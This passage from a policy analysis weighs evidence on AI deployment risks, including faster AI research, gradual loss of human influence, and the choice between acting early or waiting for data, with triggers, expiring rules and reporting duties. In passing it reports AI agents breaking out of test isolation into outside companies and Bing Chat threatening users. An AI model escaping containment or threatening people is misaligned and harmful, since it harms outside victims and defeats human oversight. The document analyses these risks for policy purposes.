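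| Simulated attacks | Simulation | None | Capability |

None of these began with a customer's ordinary use, but a break-in at an outside company is still an observed event, even if it happens during a test. Similarly, if a car maker's prototype hits a cyclist on a public road, the collision goes into the accident statistics even though nobody has bought the car. The agents' intrusion therefore belongs with the observations, listed with its date and victim, while their test score belongs in the capability column, because a test result normally documents capability, not use.

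The setting also matters when someone turns the incidents into a rate. In a hacking test, agents attack systems, sometimes with safeguards off and in numbers that few customers would run, so a writer can't apply the 29.2%, or the 700 agents out of 1,200, to a law firm's document assistant. The incidents do show that isolation failed at two leading developers, which had strong reasons to make it work.

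The lack of similar reports from ordinary use is weak evidence of safety, because few organisations yet give agents much freedom. In the survey of 196 British financial firms, only about four (2%) had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Even if each of the four had a 50% chance of an incident in a given year, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that none of them had one. Evidence from ordinary use will become informative only when many more firms have run such agents for long enough and reported what went wrong.

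### AI that speeds up AI research

One argument that worries many researchers does not depend on AI companies having customers. An AI company uses its systems to do AI research, which produces better systems that do the next round of research faster. *AI 2027* is built on this loop. If the loop ran quickly enough, capabilities could pass the point where anyone knows how to control them while most firms were still deciding whether to adopt AI. The argument requires only internal deployment, perhaps at a single company with a few thousand employees, so the loop would run the same whether the Census Bureau's adoption rate was 2.5% or 25%.

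Outside use matters only because it brings in revenue to pay for computing power. That revenue doesn't require broad adoption, since a few heavy spenders can provide most of it, as they do among Ramp's customers.

The evidence therefore has to come from inside the companies, and the companies themselves report almost all of it. Besides its figure of over 80% for merged code, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting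 four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

These shares don't measure how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equal pieces of work and AI does 26 of them without taking any staff time. Staff have 74 left to do, so the laboratory can work at most 1.35 times as fast (100 ÷ 74). Suppose instead that staff still do all 100, and AI adds 35 minor experiments that the laboratory would otherwise have skipped. AI also leads 26% of the work in this case (35 ÷ 135), but the original research goes no faster.

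The share of code written by AI has the same weakness, and writing code is only part of research. If it takes up 30% of researchers' time and AI removes 80% of that, researchers save 24% of their time, for a speed-up of about 1.3. Running experiments and interpreting the results would take as long as before. To double the pace, AI would have to cut total research time in half.

Measures of pace are therefore better evidence than measures of share. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace, despite the rapid rise in the work that Claude leads. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have lately improved about twice as fast as before, but the range is wide enough to include a much smaller change. Faster improvement could also come from more computing power or more staff, so even a clear doubling would not show that AI had caused it.

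Independent checks are few and small. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they fit the pattern in software, where the amount of code has grown much faster than the amount of finished work.

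None of this refutes the argument that AI research will speed up as AI does more of it, because that argument concerns systems better than today's. The relevant evidence is the pace of progress at companies where AI does a growing share of the research. Steady progress there would count against the argument, and progress that speeds up by more than computing power and hiring explain would support it. Surveys of AI use in other workplaces, such as dentists' offices, don't test the argument.

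People outside the company come to harm only if the company releases the system, has it stolen, uses it against others' interests or loses control of it. A writer who moves from "research is accelerating" to "the public is in danger" should say which of these they mean, because each needs its own evidence.

### Gradual loss of human influence

The argument that needs the most deployment is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), and it involves no attack, rogue agent or sudden jump in ability. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on people. The paper's main point is that this dependence is much of the reason the systems serve people. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a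 reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them.

If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, the dependence on human workers weakens. Deliberate steering weakens too, since a strike has no force when the employer doesn't need the strikers. In a hypothetical country that gets 60% of its public revenue from taxes on work, that share would fall to 30% if AI replaced half of all paid work and taxes on AI companies' profits made up the loss. The government would have as much revenue as before, but would lose a good part of its reason to care whether people can find jobs.

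Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and as more tasks seem likely to be automated, both firms and workers will invest less in human skills. Losses in one area then spread to others. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for influence over laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow them down. People could lose most of their relative influence even while living standards rose. In the worst case, they would be unable to afford land, energy or food because the economy no longer depended on them.

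This requires most major institutions to rely on AI at the same time, to the point where they could do without people. That is far more than the adoption that surveys measure. Nearly every firm could use AI every day without the process starting, if people still made the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that this reliance exists yet. They write that systems for product recommendation, trading and logistics already make a small number of choices, while individual people's decisions guide most economic activity. They also note that labour has received around 60% of US national output for over a century. These observations describe the world before the change. The rest of their argument assumes that AI will become the more competitive choice for almost everything people do.

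*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that this scenario and a similar one by the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh share a second, less obvious assumption, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. But these two trends could hinder each other. Workers who lose their wages buy less, so companies' sales fall and they have less to spend on data centres. Voters who lose their jobs may elect someone who bans the systems responsible. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that AI-driven firms could sell to one another and use their wealth to resist regulation. This works late in the process, when such firms are already powerful, but is less convincing for the early years, when they still depend on human customers and voters.

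There is little evidence on the decisions people have handed over to AI. The skill files that Lee and colleagues collected are some of the best available, but they designed their index to compare occupations, so it can't show what share of work people have delegated. The files also record the choices of individuals, not institutions, so they wouldn't include a bank's decision to have no employee review loan refusals.

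The software company with the doubling target comes closer to what the argument describes. As output grew, people reviewed a smaller share of the code changes, under the kind of competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues write about. But this is one company and one kind of decision, and the managers could quickly reverse it.

An institution can formally keep a person in a decision process and still lose the control that person was meant to provide. Suppose a council uses AI to recommend who gets social housing, and an official signs off each case. Officials overturn 80 of every 1,000 recommendations in the first year and only five in the third. Either the system has improved or the officials have stopped reading the cases. The council can find out which by planting errors in the recommendations. If officials caught 45 of 50 planted errors in the first year and catch 15 of 50 in the third,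 they have handed the decision to the system, even though they still sign off each case. Repeating such tests across many institutions would give much better evidence for or against gradual disempowerment than another survey of how many people use chatbots.

### How little research looks at AI in use

These gaps exist partly because researchers have mostly studied other topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies' research increasingly focused on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, both of which mostly happen before release.

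Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for terms related to risks in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers. The search was rough, since it would count a paper about a better financial chatbot, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. It would also miss a paper that studied real users but used none of the search terms. On some topics, so few papers matched that these errors hardly matter. The search found about 22 papers on how AI influences people's behaviour, and none of them dealt with addiction or relationships with chatbots.

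The data stop in March 2025, before OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use and most of the misuse reports and agent incidents described above, so the share may have risen since. Even if it has, the companies still hold the records of what people and agents do with their systems, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies have commercial reasons to play down what they find, and that a preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes draws attention away from harms that are already happening.

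That criticism is stronger against some arguments than others. Research on a model before release is the right way to look for a capability that one spy could misuse, or for an agent that escapes its test, because by the time the model was widely used, the harm would already have happened. Such research is much less useful for studying gradual disempowerment, which depends on what hospitals, banks and ministries do with AI over many years. Because there is little evidence from real institutions, both the people who fear gradual disempowerment and the people who dismiss it are arguing largely from assumptions.

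## Acting before deployment is documented

Governments often have to decide how to respond to AI's possible effects, such as gradual disempowerment, before anyone has good evidence of them. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove ineffective, unnecessary or even harmful, but a government that waits for conclusive evidence may act too late to prevent harm.

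Lawmakers can't solve the lack of evidence just by waiting. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and developers keep much of what they know private, including safety problems they found during development. The best systems also improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to pass, so a legislature that waits for the evidence before drafting may finish when people are already using different systems.

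The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is some evidence about the systems people have used, but very little about more capable ones. Some people infer from it that there is still plenty of time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rejects that inference and advises policymakers to treat the present evidence as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling".

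### How much evidence should a rule need?

In September 2024, after a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, 17 researchers published a joint statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argue that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks, because a major law based on a poor understanding of them could do more harm than good. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also propose a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a particular capability or a documented harm, with suitable responses. People who disagree about how likely a development is could still agree on what to do if it happens.

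Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that the companies that rules would affect hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down hazards that an opponent could use in court. Some harms leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth launch.

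Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They add that five of the 17 signatories had company ties that the statement did not disclose. The statement later noted that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument, but they don't make it wrong. The tobacco comparison has limits, as AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* concedes, because some leading figures in AI themselves warn about its risks.

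Supporters of the 2024 statement can reply that it asks for strong evidence only before highly committal policy. The signatories call for more transparency and monitoring of harm after release, and suggest that a register of capable models might help. Bommasani is also the first author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which accepts that evidence-based policy can address harms nobody has yet observed. Casper and colleagues answer that the statement gives regulators no particular role in any of this, and that its milestones are so vague that existing work arguably already meets some of them.

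Casper and colleagues propose treating substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, differently from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such process measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the US and the UK one each.

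Critics may say that process rules burden companies and make stricter rules more likely. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. The first reply is weaker for small companies that have made no such promises. The second is sound as long as competent people read the companies' reports.

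Both sides want companies to disclose more while the evidence is weak, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly on how soon the law should require disclosure. California has moved in a similar direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that policy needs empirical evidence, but the following year the state adopted SB 53, which requires companies to be transparent about their safety frameworks and report incidents.

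### A rule that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100

Whether to wait depends on the possible losses as well as on the strength of the evidence. Suppose a rule causes a loss of 10 whether AI deployment is fast or slow. It prevents a loss of 100 if deployment is fast, but there is no loss to prevent if deployment is slow. If the probability of fast deployment is *p*, the average loss without the rule is 100 × *p*, so the rule is worth adopting when *p* is above 10%.

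A government can therefore be right to adopt a rule that it probably won't need. If the probability of the loss is 20%, the rule is unnecessary four times out of five, but it still halves the expected cost from 20 to 10. The threshold also depends on how well the rule works. If the rule prevents only half the loss, it is worth adopting only when the probability is above 20%.

Now suppose the government can wait a year for data that will show for certain whether deployment is fast, and then adopt the rule only if it is. The danger is that the loss comes first. If *h* is the chance that this happens when deployment is fast, the expected cost of waiting is:

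*p* × (100 × *h* + 10 × (1 − *h*))

| Chance of fast deployment | Act now | Never act | Wait, *h* = 0% | Wait, *h* = 30% | Wait, *h* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 2 | 7.4 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 5 | 18.5 | 32 |

When the chance of fast deployment is 20%, acting now is better than waiting only if *h* is above 44%. When the chance is 50%, that threshold falls to 11%.

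Real data are never certain. Suppose the chance of fast deployment is 20%, and the data correctly indicate it 70% of the time but also give a false alarm in 30% of the cases where deployment is slow. Even if the harm never comes early, waiting has an expected loss of 9.8, only slightly less than acting now. Of that loss, 6 comes from fast deployment that goes undetected, 2.4 from false alarms, and 1.4 from rules the government adopts when it needs them. A 2% chance of early harm is enough to give acting now the lower expected loss. If nobody collects data during the year, waiting has no advantage in this example.

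Anyone who proposes waiting for more data should say which data will arrive, when, and how likely the harm is before then. Spending a year testing the £45 billion savings estimate would at worst delay some savings. Waiting a year to act on AI agents is riskier, because agents broke into outside companies in 2026 while their developers were still testing them.

### Rules that respond to a measurement

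*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive governance as an answer to the dilemma. Under this approach, institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what is uncertain, monitor the results and revise the rules. One method is to write a rule that takes effect only when a measurement crosses a threshold. This lets legislators settle the response in advance instead of spending years on it after the warning.

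Bengio and colleagues report that 12 AI companies published or updated voluntary safety frameworks in 2025, many of which commit the company to specific measures if a model reaches a certain capability. For example, a developer may promise extra security measures and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices create biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards that year because of this possibility. But outsiders have done little to check whether companies keep these commitments, and a company can drop a capability from its framework, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its risk ratings.

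Legal triggers have a different weakness. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, and in 2024 Bommasani and colleagues found no solid evidence for such numbers. Developers can now also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Casper and colleagues defend these thresholds for process rules, because a company that crosses one by mistake only has to do extra paperwork. That argument is good support for deciding who must register a model this way, but weak support for banning models.

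CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that U.S. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. With this trigger, nobody has to prove that AI caused the job losses. But the trigger might not be met under the pattern in the ADP payroll records, where employers hired fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI while total employment rose. Even if it were, graduates who have never had a job generally can't claim unemployment benefits.

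A trigger also needs a measure that stays the same. A law set to take effect once 15% of American firms used AI would have come into force in November 2025, mostly because the Census Bureau had changed its question. An adoption trigger comes far too late for dangers that require little deployment. Capability tests and serious incidents are better triggers for those.

### Rules that expire

An expiry date limits the cost of a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. In the example, suppose the rule costs 4 in its first year and 6 afterwards, and the chance of fast deployment is 20%. A one-year rule that the government renews only if the data show fast deployment costs 5.2 on average (4 + 20% of 6), compared with 10 for a permanent rule. Waiting without any rule costs less than either, but only if the chance of early harm is below about 18%. The temporary rule saves less when most of the cost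 comes at the start. If companies have to spend 8 of the 10 in the first year to comply, it costs 8.4 on average.

Expiry dates can also do harm. A divided legislature may let a useful rule lapse or renew a useless one without reviewing it. A law with an expiry date should therefore fund an evaluation and require it before the deadline.

A temporary policy has to be short relative to how fast its subject changes. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The ban was formally temporary, but it would have lasted almost four times as long as ChatGPT had then existed.

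### Duties to report

A duty to report is less burdensome than most restrictions, and it can provide the data needed for the other rules. The table lists some of the main examples and their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Documentation of general-purpose models; for the most advanced ones, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | Act in force since 2024; code available since 2025 |
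| California SB 53 | Transparency about developers' safety frameworks, and incident reports | Adopted in 2025 |
| New York's layoff notices | Whether automation is a reason for a mass layoff | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Notice of mass layoffs that AI is responsible for, and a quarterly state summary | Signed in September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |
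| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly reports on AI-related layoffs from major companies and federal agencies | Proposed in both houses of Congress |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Voluntary reports on how organisations use AI | Proposed in the Senate |

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to judge how laws such as SB 53 affect risk. More proposals have followed, including a September 2026 Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Incident reports matter because the public has learned of some break-ins by AI agents from the developers, who could have kept them secret.

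New York's experience shows that a badly designed disclosure duty can produce little information. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no New York notice has cited AI. Nationwide, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts announced between January and November 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. New York has roughly 6% of American jobs, so a proportional share would be about 8,500. Small layoffs and announced cuts that never happen may explain some of the difference, but its size suggests that many employers give investors and the state different explanations, or don't know what the form means by automation. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, says that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

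Layoff notices would also miss changes within jobs. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that experts think AI's biggest effect may be to change the tasks people do at work, not to cause mass unemployment.

Better survey questions could fill some of these gaps. Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI* describes a letter from nine senators who want the federal survey of job openings and turnover to ask how many hires, postings and layoffs are directly related to AI. They also want it to record the occupations and wages of people who join or leave a firm. The second request is more useful because employers know whom they hired and for what job, but can only guess how many of those hires are "related to AI". Researchers could then compare hiring in occupations more and less exposed to AI without relying on anyone's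 explanation.

The two federal bills differ mainly in whether companies must report. The Clarity Act would make reports compulsory. Maruccia reports in *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal* that its sponsor, Josh Hawley, supports it by warning that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years, but the case for collecting the data would be just as good if that warning were wrong. Under the Workforce Transparency Act, reporting would be voluntary, and agencies could not draw an "adverse inference" about organisations that decline, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support this bill. Their data on which tasks people use AI for would be valuable, but a voluntary system would allow the selective disclosure that Casper and colleagues criticise.

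### A specification for an honest policy paper

A policy paper can make its evidence easy to check by listing the label, original source, date and denominator for each main claim, as the labelling procedure calls for. It should also list, for each claim, the observation that would change the recommendation.

Authors are most likely to leave out the last entry, because it commits them to changing the recommendation if a particular observation is made. If no observation would change a recommendation, it doesn't depend on the claim.

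The press release for the Workforce Transparency Act, reproduced in Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*, contains two claims that can serve as test cases. Senator Ted Budd refers to "the expansion of productivity we are seeing as a result of innovation". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that supports the bill, says that more than a hundred thousand Americans have already lost their jobs in AI-driven layoffs. The case for the bill doesn't depend on either claim, because the bill is meant to find out whether such claims are true. But a policy paper would depend on them if it used the first to recommend a tax credit for firms that adopt AI and the second to recommend a retraining fund for workers displaced by AI.

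| Entry | Benefit: AI is expanding productivity | Harm: AI-driven layoffs have cost over 100,000 Americans their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Assumption | Assumption about the cause, even if the number comes from employers' announcements |
| Source | None given | None given; the Challenger count is a possible source |
| Date | None given beyond "we are seeing" | None given beyond "already"; the Challenger count for 2026 runs to November |
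| Denominator | Missing: output per hour in which firms? | Missing; in the Challenger count, about 680,000 announced cuts for all reasons |
| What would change the recommendation | After three years, firms that adopted AI have raised output per hour no faster than similar firms that didn't | Firms that cited AI have cut no more jobs than similar firms that don't use it, or have hired other people for the same work |

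The paper could still make both recommendations, but it would have to word them differently. For the tax credit, it would report that 89% of the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity over three years, and give reasons to expect the next three to be different. The productivity indicators that Federal Reserve staff follow could help test that expectation. For the retraining fund, it would say that employers blamed AI for 21% of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2026, and that nobody has established how many of those cuts AI caused. A fund open to anyone who loses a job in an exposed occupation would not need an answer to that question first.
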